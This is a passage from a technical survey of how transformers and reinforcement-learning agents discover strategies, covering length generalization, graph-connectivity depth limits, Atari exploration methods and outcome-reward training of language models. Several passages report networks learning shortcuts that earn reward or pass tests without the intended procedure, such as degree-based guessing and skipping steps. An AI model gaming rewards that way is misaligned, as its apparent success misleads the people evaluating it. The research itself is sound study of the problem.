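The gaps between neighboring numbers explain this. To continue a sorted list, the network has to find the next larger number in the input. If 16 numbers come from the range 1 to 128, the average gap is nearly eight, so the next number is usually easy to distinguish. With 64 numbers the average gap is two, and with 128 every gap is one. Attention in the one-layer solution spreads over several nearby numbers, which is good enough when the gaps are large. In the two-layer solution, the first layer handles most small gaps and the second handles most large ones. The first layer also seems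 to give the second a rough upper limit on the next number, which narrows the search.

The one-layer networks fail on runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists, but random lists of 16 numbers, the training length, almost never exposed this flaw. Longer tests reveal such flaws because they make rare cases common. Testing deliberately chosen short lists would also have revealed this one.

Both solutions fit the training data, so training gave no reason to prefer either. When the two layers started with weights of the same size, 26 out of 100 runs reached the two-layer solution. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised that to all 100, and making the first layer's 20% larger lowered it to zero. Wider networks were less likely to reach the solution that extends. With numbers up to 256, every run at width 32 reached it, and none did at width 80.

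Using both layers is not always better. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same design to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that relied on one layer kept working on longer lists than those that used both. Networks that used both failed when many numbers were close to the smallest, which happens more often in long lists.

These results complicate the conjecture by Zhou and colleagues. A short program can sort lists, and some networks worked on longer lists even though all their training lists had the same length. But the fact that a short program exists didn't determine which solution a given network learned.

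*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that no general formula can give the length of training examples needed for a learned rule to work on all longer inputs. The result concerns an ideal learner that sees the correct label for every string up to some length and knows a limit on the size of the rule. For rules that need two or more layers, the required length grows with that limit faster than any function a program can compute. The proof constructs rules that accept a string only if the counts of its letters solve a given equation. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a whole-number solution, so a rule may reject every string up to an enormous length and then accept one.

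The result is less discouraging for transformers that compute with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. For them, Yang and colleagues prove that a length exponential in the size of the rule is always enough to guarantee success at longer lengths, and is sometimes necessary. This is the worst case, and a simple task such as adding with the units digit first may need a much shorter length. But even perfect success at short lengths doesn't guarantee success at longer ones unless we know something about the rule or the network.

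### How many steps fit into a fixed number of layers

A network with the right strategy can still run out of layers. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out the limit for deciding which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them. They used a simplified transformer that keeps the output of each layer separate instead of adding it to the previous ones. With L layers, it can solve every graph whose diameter is at most

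3ᴸ

where the diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between connected nodes. The limit is 3 steps for one layer, 9 for two and 27 for three.

The distance triples with each layer because of how attention combines information. Suppose each node has a list of the nodes within r steps of it. If two nodes' lists overlap, the nodes are at most 2r steps apart. Attention detects the overlap and copies in the other node's list, which adds another r steps. Ye and colleagues also proved that, if no weights are negative, a network with L layers fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. Networks trained without that restriction had the same limits in practice. They were more than 99% accurate up to 9 steps with two layers and up to 27 steps with three, but unreliable beyond that.

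This limit also affects what a network learns. In a random graph, nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large connected part, so guessing that two such nodes are connected is often right. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the network to trace a path between them, only this guess can reduce the error, so training strengthens it. Training on graphs with separate parts weakens it, because the guess gives wrong answers there. Ye and colleagues proved, for their simplified transformer, that the balance between these two kinds of graph determines whether the network learns to guess or to trace paths.

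An ordinary two-layer transformer had the same problem. After training on random 20-node graphs, it was almost perfect on new random graphs but almost always wrong on a graph made of two separate ten-node chains. The ends of each chain are nine steps apart, which is within the limit for two layers. A network of the same design solved the chains after training only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine. In the simplified model, including a small share of deeper graphs in the training data did no harm.

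Training only on graphs that are too easy doesn't work either. A one-layer network trained on graphs with diameters of up to two failed on longer paths, although its limit was a diameter of three. The best training set included graphs at the limit and none beyond it.

The limit doesn't explain every failure. Ye and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with more layers on the unrestricted random graphs, and those failed on the chains too. The limit for three layers is a diameter of 27, and a graph with 20 nodes can't have a diameter above 19, so the deeper networks' shortcut can't have come from graphs beyond their limit. They may have failed because too few training graphs were near their limit, as in the one-layer experiment.

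This is the clearest case so far of a network's capacity affecting which strategy it discovers. Adding easier problems helped with parity and star graphs because it gave the network partial credit, but adding problems beyond the network's capacity can hinder discovery by rewarding guesses that happen to be right.

### Where execution fails first

A network can run a procedure on longer inputs than it could discover it on when each extra step repeats an operation it already performs and the inputs still resemble those in training. Adding from the units digit up is an example because a 60-digit sum needs the same small operation at each digit as a 16-digit sum. Execution fails at shorter lengths than discovery when the network has too few layers for the number of steps, or when its intermediate results deteriorate as it runs.

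A *looped transformer* runs its input through the same layers repeatedly, so it isn't limited to a fixed number of layers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trains such networks on final answers and matches the number of loops to the length of the problem. On addition, parity and copying, the networks worked on longer inputs than the standard methods in the paper's comparison did. However, the number of loops gives the network some information about how many steps the problem has.

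Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied how two looped designs work and where they fail. In their main task, the network starts from one item, follows a list of relations from item to item, and reports the last item it reaches. The networks were trained on lists of at most 11 relations, using only the final answers. One design runs one loop for each item in the input. It keeps the current item in a fixed place and updates it at every loop. With 14 relations, it still got every intermediate item right.

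The network failed on problems with 29 relations. Between relations 12 and 19, it followed the next relation correctly only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced its record of the current item with the record from the same loop on a shorter version of the problem, accuracy rose to 84%, even though the rest of the network still had the full-length input. The network could therefore still carry out the operation, but the longer input had corrupted the value it was working on.

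In the other design, the network could lose the ability to use a correct intermediate result. After additional loops, the researchers could still read one such result from the network's internal state 97% of the time, but the network gave the correct next item a probability of only 4%, compared with 65% when the result was fresh. Adding a single fixed adjustment to the internal state raised that probability to 70%. Neither design showed reliable recovery from its own errors. In the design that broke down at 29 relations, steps became less reliable on longer inputs, so its success rate fell faster than it would have with a constant error rate per step.

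Liang and colleagues also found that solving longer problems doesn't prove that a network follows the intended steps. In another task, the network repeatedly multiplied a number by a given factor and added 1, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50, multiplying by 10 and then by 5, adding 1 each time, gives 6 whatever the starting number was. A network can therefore ignore everything before those two steps. Both designs solved longer problems more often when the modulus had factors like these than when it was prime. In several of those cases, the researchers could hardly find the early intermediate results inside the network.

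A related design feeds the network's last internal state back in as its next input, without turning it into a word. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* trained this and other versions of one small transformer on graph problems three to six steps deep, then tested them on problems seven to twelve steps deep. The versions with recurrent internal states did best on the deeper problems, without being shown the intermediate steps. They used six rounds of internal computation, so a single round can cover more than one step of the graph. The version trained to write out the shortest path did worst. It tended to choose its first step based on how many edges each neighboring node had, a shortcut similar to the one Ye and colleagues found.

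Step supervision can make a strategy easier to find, but the model must still write a long text without mistakes. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) compared language models that wrote a proof before judging a logical statement true or false with models that answered at once. They trained both on the shorter half of the proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones. Writing the proof helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. On a narrow family of statements with very long proofs, it lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy by as much as 50 percentage points.

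Many of those failures came from proofs that never reached an answer. When the models finished a proof, they made fewer wrong judgments than the models that answered directly. The direct models didn't need to work through the proofs internally to do better overall, since they only had to choose between true and false.

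## Montezuma's Revenge and the method of starting near the goal

Most of the networks described so far learned from correct final answers, but a network learning a video game gets only a score. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 game, became the standard test of exploration because its first points are hard to reach.

The player controls a small figure in a labyrinth of rooms, and the first reward is a key in the starting room. To get it, the figure must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump onto a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent that has followed seven instructions of this kind still has no points. Walking off a platform or touching the skull kills the figure. Each move also takes many decisions. According to *Playing Atari Games with Deep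 Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), early agents chose one of 18 joystick actions every four frames, which is about 15 choices a second.

The deep Q-network (DQN) was an early system that learned many Atari games from the screen and the score alone. On Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). An average human scores 4,753.

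Random play does find the key, about once in half a million steps, according to Salimans and Chen (2018) in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. DQN's 200 million frames contain 50 million decisions, so random play would have reached the key roughly a hundred times. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) therefore caution in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that early failures on this game may not have been failures of exploration. They note that later agents reliably scored about 2,500 without any special exploration method. Getting further was much harder, because even a perfect player needs hundreds of steps between one reward and the next.

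### Why random exploration takes exponentially long

A *combination lock* shows the problem without the game's other difficulties. It has H positions in a row and two possible actions at each. In the version used by *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), the right action moves the learner one position forward and the wrong action sends it back to the start. Suppose the only reward comes at the end. A learner that acts at random makes all H choices correctly with probability 1/2ᴴ, so its first success takes on average

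2ᴴ attempts

For 20 positions that is about a million attempts, and for 40 it is about a trillion. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this lock to prove that a common exploration method needs exponentially many attempts.

As in the six-step example, the learner has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, estimates how much reward will follow each action. If the estimates all start at zero, they stay at zero until the learner makes the whole sequence of right choices once, as *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) points out.

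On the lock, however, the learner can see which position it is in. It can remember the moves that took it farthest, repeat them and then try a new action. Each failed attempt rules out one wrong action, so a lock with 20 positions takes at most 21 attempts. The extra information comes from seeing where each action leads, not from the reward.

### A bonus for unfamiliar screens

A game has far too many possible screens for an agent to visit each one repeatedly and count its visits. Burda and colleagues estimated how unfamiliar a screen is with a method called *random network distillation*. They gave one network random weights and never trained it. A second network learned to predict the first one's output on the screens that the agent saw. For a screen x, the agent received a bonus equal to the prediction error,

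i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is the fixed network and f̂ is the one in training. The error is large on new screens and shrinks as they become familiar. An agent therefore earns something for entering a new room even if its score in the game doesn't change.

Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus for failing to predict what would happen next. They used *sticky actions*, a standard test condition in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary, and it averaged 400 points. Predicting the output of a fixed random network avoids this problem. The output depends only on the current screen, so random events don't make it unpredictable.

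With random network distillation, the agent averaged 8,152 points. Without a bonus, the same standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), averaged 2,497. One longer run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. Even when the researchers hid the game's score from the agent, it consistently found more than half the rooms.

The bonus helped less with decisions whose benefits come much later. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room lies behind two of the doors. To get there, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the points for opening them. It did so only rarely and by accident. On Pitfall, another game with very rare rewards, it never found a positive reward.

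Scores like these also depend on the rest of the agent. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same improved version of DQN. An older bonus, based on estimates of how often the agent had seen similar screens, did as well as the newer ones and reached about 5,000 points. The benchmark left out other parts of the method by Burda and colleagues, so it did not fully test their agent.

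### One demonstration, learned from the end

Salimans and Chen avoided most of the search by supplying a path through the game. They recorded themselves playing for about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points. They then started training their agent near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score from that point on, the program moved the starting point further back.

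In the example of the first key, the agent starts right in front of the key, where a single jump is enough to reach it. Once the agent can make that jump consistently, it starts halfway up the ladder, then just before the skull, then on the rope, and eventually at the normal start. At each new stage, it has already learned most of what remains, so it has little left to discover.

Salimans and Chen measured how much starting near the goal helps on a task almost identical to the combination lock. The agent learns the last action first, then the one before it, and so on. It needs on the order of N steps to learn the right action at each of N positions, so training time grows in proportion to N² instead of 2ᴺ. For N = 20, N² is 400 and 2ᴺ is about a million.

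On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent finished with 74,500 points, more than the score in the recording. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. They used the recording only for starting points and a score to match. They trained the agent with PPO and never trained it to copy the recorded actions.

This experiment therefore comes close to isolating the difficulty of discovering a strategy. The game's rewards and the learning algorithm were ordinary, and the agent still had to learn its own actions. Given the demonstration's path, it learned to play for about 12 minutes and beat the demonstration. Expert human players score more than ten times as much as the demonstration, so the agent was still far from the best possible play.

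However, the comparison with the 2,497 points that PPO scored in the experiments by Burda and colleagues is not controlled. Salimans and Chen trained for about 50 billion frames, roughly 25 times as many as in most of those experiments. They also found that they needed a much larger network than usual to beat such a long demonstration. A direct test would train the same network for just as long from the normal start. On the simple lock, they changed only the starting point, and the amount of training needed no longer grew exponentially.

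The method also needs a game that can be reset to any saved moment, and this agent relied on the game responding predictably. When Salimans and Chen tested it with sticky actions, which repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. This was not far above the result for random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues had trained and tested with sticky actions. The method worked much worse on Pitfall and Gravitar. Salimans and Chen suspected that those games were harder to see on a low-resolution screen, and they found no settings that worked for the whole training process.

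### An archive of places to return to

Go-Explore replaces the human demonstration with one that a program finds by itself. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier agents explored badly because they forgot how to reach promising places, and because the random actions meant for exploring threw them off course when they tried to return.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of every place it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a coarse gray picture and treats screens with the same picture as the same place. It then picks a place from the archive, restores the game to that point and takes up to 100 random actions. It adds any new places to the archive, along with the moves that led to them. If it finds a better route to a known place, it replaces the old route.

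This is much like the 21-attempt method for the combination lock. The search uses no trained network. Random actions are enough because each burst starts from a place the program has already reached. *Go-Explore* (2019), an early report on the method, notes that classical planning algorithms score 0 on Montezuma's Revenge because there are too many possible situations to search.

The search produces a list of moves that may fail if the game responds even slightly differently. In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a network with sticky actions, using a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method and ten of the program's own runs as demonstrations. Discovering a strategy and learning to execute it were therefore separate stages, and only the second used a neural network.

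The trained networks averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. On Pitfall they averaged 6,954, where earlier agents tested with sticky actions had scored nothing. Starting near the end of a demonstration can therefore produce an agent that copes with randomness, as long as the training includes some, and the method's earlier failure on Pitfall was not inherent to it.

When the researchers defined a place by its room, the figure's position, the level and the keys held, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. This definition relied on human knowledge of what matters in the game. Another version used the same knowledge but trained a network to travel back to places in the archive instead of restoring saved moments. It averaged 97,728 points, so restoring the game makes the search much more efficient but isn't essential.

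### Where the hard cases are now

Go-Explore beat the average human score on all 11 Atari games that researchers still considered unsolved or especially hard to explore. These games are therefore no longer an open test of whether a machine can find such rare rewards at all.

Researchers still use the games to study how much an agent can learn from a single continuous stream of play. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an agent that learns skills for moving between weakly connected parts of a game. It learns them from screen images, without needing points. It achieved the best results so far among single-stream agents on a set of ten difficult games, with its largest gains on games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

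For language models, the hard cases are problems that a model fails repeatedly. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) selected mathematics problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,000 mathematics problems that an eight-billion-parameter model had failed in all 512 attempts.

Qu and colleagues tried to make the model's choices more random with an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. The model solved no more of the hard problems than it did with ordinary training, and its output became so random that it never recovered. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that such a bonus made training collapse sooner, partly because it made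 irrelevant words more likely. Unlike random network distillation, an entropy bonus rewards random choices whether or not they lead anywhere new.

### Starting a language model partway through a solution

Restarting partway suits language models. A model continues the text it is given, so researchers can start it at any point in a solution by pasting the earlier part into the prompt. They don't need to restore a game, and the pasted text is the same every time. Beliaev's experiments, in which the starting point moved back until the model worked unaided, closely resembled those of Salimans and Chen.

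POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) uses the opening of a human-written solution. For each problem, Qu and colleagues tried openings of several lengths and chose the shortest that let the model succeed at least once. If none did, they used an opening of random length, less than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model with outcome reward on an equal mixture of the original problems and versions with the opening included. For the latter, they instructed the model to study the partial solution and continue it, but never trained it to reproduce the opening.

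The table shows results for prompts that contain no partial solutions. The hard problems were used in training, and HMMT 2025 is a separate mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Outcome reward on the original problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
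| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

The model kept the skill without the help, but ordinary training also did better than the selection of problems would suggest. A problem that the model solves 0.6% of the time has almost an even chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, so many of these problems were probably just within reach of outcome reward. POPE beat ordinary training by only about two percentage points on single attempts, though by almost ten on pass@16. Its advantage was much larger when the researchers added 1,000 easy problems, which cut the single-attempt success rate of ordinary training to 2.2% but left POPE at 14.0%.

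Fine-tuning on the human solutions made the model worse at the competition than before training, but the same solutions helped when used only as starting points. Qu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between how people write solutions and how the model reasons.

### Why the skill can outlast the help

Salimans and Chen found it vital to move the starting point back gradually, but POPE keeps each opening fixed. Qu and colleagues suggest that a language model doesn't need the gradual change because it often goes back over earlier steps while reasoning. This gives it practice working from points closer to the original problem, including some it could have reached unaided.

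To test this explanation, they told the model to continue from the partial solution without repeating or referring to it. The model then solved more problems when it had the partial solution, but did worse than under standard POPE when it didn't. This supports their explanation, although the new instruction may have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

PrefixRL, the method in the paper by Setlur and colleagues, uses the model's own solutions. The researchers sampled attempts at each problem until one succeeded, then cut that solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of the way through. They trained the model on the three partial solutions and the original problem, and based the weight updates only on the text the model added. This resembles Go-Explore, where a program first finds a successful run and a network then learns from starting points along it.

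With equal computing power, including the computation used to find the solutions, PrefixRL did much better than the best alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the same solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning. On the original training problems, without partial solutions to start from, its accuracy was 45 percentage points higher for a Llama model and 30 points higher for a Qwen model. The Llama model's single-attempt score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training set, rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Training the Llama model with the Qwen model's partial solutions worked about as well as training it with its own.

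In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on problems with partial solutions. The model still got better at the original problems, which it had never trained on. It improved much more slowly when all the partial solutions were very long, because it practiced only the last part of each solution.

The model also did more than memorize the text it received. On one problem, many of the partial solutions mentioned a particular theorem, and at first the model used that theorem in about 90% of its continuations. During training it gradually switched to another theorem, which it had initially used less than 2% of the time. Its approach to the original problem changed in the same way. Setlur and colleagues think this happens because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change learned in one setting affects the other.

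The PrefixRL paper also proves that, in some cases, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only as a fixed power of that length under PrefixRL. With PrefixRL, the model learns the last actions first, as on the combination lock. The proof covers a worst case and an idealized training algorithm, so it doesn't predict how large the gain will be on real problems.

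### Worked examples that disappear

Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning, Agashe and colleagues' method of gradually removing worked examples from prompts, gives less direct help. The examples show how to solve other problems of the same kind, so the model never sees part of the solution to the problem it is working on. For the puzzle tasks, each prompt with examples contained two, drawn from a set of 20 with reasoning written by GPT-5.2.

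Adding examples to the prompt raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on a word-sorting task only from 1% to 9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its success rate without examples to 53%, and training with temporary examples raised it to 76%. In one case, the model trained with temporary examples compared the letters' numerical codes step by step, much as the examples did, while the model from ordinary training gave a vague explanation and the wrong order.

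In the training runs that Agashe and colleagues plotted, the model kept its advantage as the examples disappeared. But starting with examples in more of the prompts did not always help. On a puzzle about finding the rule behind rows of numbers, the model succeeded 31% of the time when training started with examples in half of the prompts, 26% when it used no examples, and 23% when it started with examples in every prompt. The researchers think that too many examples kept the model from learning to solve problems by itself.

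All three methods need some successful work to start from. POPE requires a human solution, and Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning requires solved examples. PrefixRL can use the model's own solutions, but the first one for each problem must still be found by blind search, which takes 1/p attempts on average for a model that succeeds with probability p. If the model solves a problem once in a billion attempts and nobody else has a solution, there is in practice no partial solution to start from.

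## Step-by-step reasoning learned from final answers, with and without easy examples

Starting a model partway through a solution works only if someone, or the model itself, has already solved the problem. Training on easier problems of the same kind requires only answers that a program can check. Mixing in easier problems helped networks that had to answer directly learn parity and path-finding. It also helps models that write out a chain of thought and are rewarded only for the final answer, and two theoretical papers from 2026 explain why.

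### Two chains and a starting point

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analyzed a simple path-finding task. The input lists the edges of two separate chains in no particular order and then names a starting node. The model has to name the last node of the chain that the starting node belongs to. With five nodes in each chain, the graph might be

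```
3 → 8 → 1 → 10 → 6
9 → 2 → 7 → 4 → 5
```

If the starting node is 8, the answer is 6. The model can write any number of nodes before answering, and the attempt ends when it writes either 6 or 5, the two possible answers. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The direct strategy is to follow the edges and write 1, 10, 6.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that, if a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task reliably for every chain length when it has to answer at once. Earlier work showed that such a transformer, if it stores numbers with limited precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Anything that solved the chain task could also work out the result of a long series of shuffles of five objects. That problem is among the hardest in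 a class called NC¹, whose circuits get slowly deeper as the input grows. The conjecture is that the two classes differ, in which case the shallow circuits can't solve the chain task, and neither can the transformer. The result also holds if the model can write a number of intermediate steps that stays fixed as the chain gets longer.

This is a limit on capacity, so no training method could get around it. Direct answers are still possible on short chains, and the small network that Saparov and colleagues trained traced routes of up to 20 steps internally. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a single layer is enough once the model can write as many nodes as it needs, because at each step it only has to look up the edge that leaves the current node and write the node at the other end.

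A high reward doesn't guarantee that the model has found this strategy. The same one-layer design can learn to step backward most of the time, forward occasionally, and almost never onto the other chain. It could then move back and forth along the right chain for an arbitrarily long time before reaching the end, and still earn nearly the full reward. So it isn't obvious that training on final answers should lead to the direct strategy, or to any strategy.

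### When success is a coin flip

A problem's difficulty depends on how far the starting node is from the end of its chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved two theorems about policy gradient training on chains of n nodes.

In the first, a share c of the training problems start within some fixed distance of the end, such as five steps. Training then reaches weights that take each step forward with probability at least 1 − ε, in a time proportional to

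n² / (c · ε²)

The model takes forward steps this reliably from any starting node, including nodes at distances missing from its training. The proof also requires all the other training problems to be fairly long, but in experiments, training worked with intermediate lengths too.

In the second theorem, there are no easy problems, and every starting node is at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end. For any training time shorter than

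ε² · e^(κn)

the model then behaves almost exactly as it did before training, in the sense that the probability of any outcome has changed by at most ε. The constant κ depends on that fraction and on the model's initial behavior.

The proofs of both theorems depend on what the reward measures when the model is still bad at the task. At first the model prefers forward steps only weakly and often jumps to some other part of the graph. Because the two chains are symmetric, a model that has made a long jump, one that changes its distance from the end by at least two nodes, is equally likely to finish on either chain. If h is the chance of making at least one long jump and S is the chance of finishing on the right chain without one, the success rate is

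(1 − h) · S + h / 2

Suppose the model makes a long jump on 20% of its steps and moves forward on the rest. From two steps away, it succeeds 82% of the time. From 60 steps away, it succeeds 50.0001% of the time, because it almost certainly jumps at least once. If it improves slightly and jumps on 19% of its steps, its success rate rises by 0.8 percentage points on the short problem and by less than a ten-thousandth of a point on the long one. Policy gradient updates the model based on such differences, so long problems provide almost no training signal.

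Half of the attempts on a long chain succeed, but those successes give hardly any information about which steps were good, as with lucky guesses on a star graph. This failure is different from the dead zone.

Easy problems help because the model uses the same weights to choose the next step at every position. When training on short problems makes long jumps rarer, they also become rarer on long problems, and the reward there begins to depend on what the model does. The same gradient makes backward steps less likely, so training arrives at the direct strategy rather than the wandering one.

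The theorems cover a very simple learner, a one-layer model with linear attention, which omits the usual step that turns attention scores into proportions. Training changes only the attention weights and uses the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from samples. The theorems also assume that the model starts out more likely to step forward than backward, which stands in for what a language model learns in pretraining.

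Most of these assumptions don't seem to matter much. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained one-layer models from tiny random weights, adjusting every weight and using sampled attempts. On chains of 12 nodes, a model trained only on problems of up to four steps solved every test problem of up to 11 steps by going straight to the end. A model trained on all distances did slightly worse, answering 99.3% correctly and taking a direct route in 94.2% of cases.

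### The same contrast in language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model, on systems of equations. Each problem has 15 variables and a shuffled list of equations such as x₂ = x₃ + x₁₀, where every value is 0 or 1 and addition is modulo 2. The model has to find the value of one variable. A problem's complexity is the number of variables on the longest chain of dependencies leading to that variable. The researchers prompted the model to show its reasoning but didn't explain how to reason, and the reward depended only on the final answer and its format.

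All the tests used problems of complexity 15. The researchers repeated the main comparison with a Llama model of about the same size.

| Complexity of the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 13, 14 and 15 | 52.9% | not tested |
| 5, 10 and 15 | 96.8% | not tested |
| All levels up to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| All levels up to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

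The answer is always 0 or 1, so guessing gets 50%. With 1,000 test problems, 52.9% is barely distinguishable from guessing, so the models learned little or nothing from training on the test distribution. Models trained only on problems up to complexity 10 did far better, although none of those problems were as hard as the ones in the test.

Comparing the second and third rows tests whether a mixture helps just because it is more varied. Both mixtures contain three levels of complexity, and a third of the problems in each are at the hardest level, but only the mixture with easy problems worked.

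The failure on hard problems resembles the coin flips in the theory more than the dead zone. Training sampled eight attempts per problem, and if a model guesses at random, more than 99% of such groups contain both right and wrong answers. Qwen made about 410,000 attempts over 800 updates, so it had plenty of rewards to learn from. Its training curve had leveled off, though it might still have learned with more training. Every run used the same network, so capacity can't explain the difference.

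But the models need some problems that are not too easy. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that models trained only on very simple problems also failed at complexity 15, and they leave open what the minimum mixture is. Their one-layer models did generalize from four steps to 11, probably because such a model has only one rule for choosing its next step. A language model can solve a very short problem in many other ways, some of which won't work on a long one.

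To see what strategy Qwen had learned, the researchers used a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies. GPT-5.1 classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the target and then computing the values forward. The reward did not require this strategy. Because the sample excludes incorrect solutions, it doesn't show what the model did when it failed.

### How the gradient shrinks with each step

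In the chain task, the model learns which way to step. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied a model that can already carry out each step and has to learn how to put the steps together. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Given a starting state and a list of L operations, the model has to apply the operations in order, writing each intermediate state as it goes, and report the final state. The researchers pretrained and froze the part of the network that applies one operation. Only the attention can change, and it has to learn which operation comes next.

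If there are d possible states, the success rate is approximately

1/d + (1 − 1/d) · Δᴸ

Here Δ measures how reliable a single step is. It is the probability of writing the correct next state minus the probability of writing some particular unrelated state. The formula has the same form as the one for the chain task, with a lucky guess plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The gradient is proportional to

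Δᴸ · (1 − Δ)

The first factor is small when the model can't yet complete all the steps, and the second is small when the model has little left to learn. If Δ is one half, the gradient on a 45-step problem is about a trillion times smaller than on a five-step problem.

Huang and colleagues proved that outcome reward is enough for problems up to a certain length. For problems more than twice that long, the initial gradient is exponentially small in the number of steps. Step supervision avoids this difficulty because it scores each intermediate state separately, given the correct state before it. Huang and colleagues proved that it succeeds well beyond the length at which outcome reward stalls.

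A small experiment with 96 states was consistent with this. The model, trained by outcome reward on problems of a single length, quickly learned five-step problems but made little progress on 15-step or 45-step ones.

### How far apart the difficulty levels can be

Most reinforcement learning mixes problems of many difficulties. Huang and colleagues showed that such a mixture can act as a curriculum even if nobody sorts the problems by difficulty. Easy problems have the larger gradient at first, so the model learns them first. What it learns makes slightly harder problems feasible, and their gradient then becomes the larger one.

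Whether this goes smoothly depends on the ratio between neighboring difficulty levels. Suppose the attention gives the correct operation w times as much weight as each of the others. Its share of the total is then

w / (w + L − 1)

If w is 20, the correct operation gets 83% of the attention on a five-step problem but only 37% on a 35-step problem, because the longer problem has more wrong operations that also get attention. To reach 83%, w has to rise to 70 for 15 steps and 170 for 35 steps.

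Until the model starts succeeding on the longer problems, the shorter ones have to supply the gradient for this increase. But as the model gets better at the short problems, it makes fewer errors on them and their gradient shrinks. If the next level is only slightly harder, it starts to contribute while the model is still making some errors on the current one. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. If the next level is much harder, the model first has to become almost perfect at the current level with a gradient that has nearly vanished, so the reward on the harder problems stays flat for a long time and then jumps.

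The theorems put a number on the difference. Let C be the number of steps in the shortest problems, which is also a length that the model can learn without help, and let R be the ratio between one level and the next. Apart from factors that both cases share, the wait between mastering one level and visible progress on the next is

- about d^(C − 1) updates if R is very large
- at most about d^(CR/(C + R) − 1) updates if R is moderate.

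With C = 10, a very large ratio gives d⁹, a ratio of 3 gives at most d^1.3, and a ratio of 7 gives at most d^3.1. These formulas describe the limit of a very large number of states, so they don't predict how many updates a real model needs. The bound gets worse as the gaps widen, but the formulas don't identify a ratio at which steady progress turns into waiting.

In the experiment with 96 states, training on a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems progressed fairly steadily from each length to the next. With only 5- and 35-step problems, the reward on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout. The longest problems in the second mixture were shorter than those in the first, so the failure came from the gap between lengths and not from length alone.

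The long wait and sudden jump, which Huang and colleagues compare to grokking, are closer to the parity pattern because the training reward itself stays flat during the wait.

### Multiplication again, with written working

Huang and colleagues also trained language models to multiply two N-digit numbers. Unlike the networks that had to answer immediately, these models could write thousands of tokens of working first. They earned a reward only if the final product was exactly correct.

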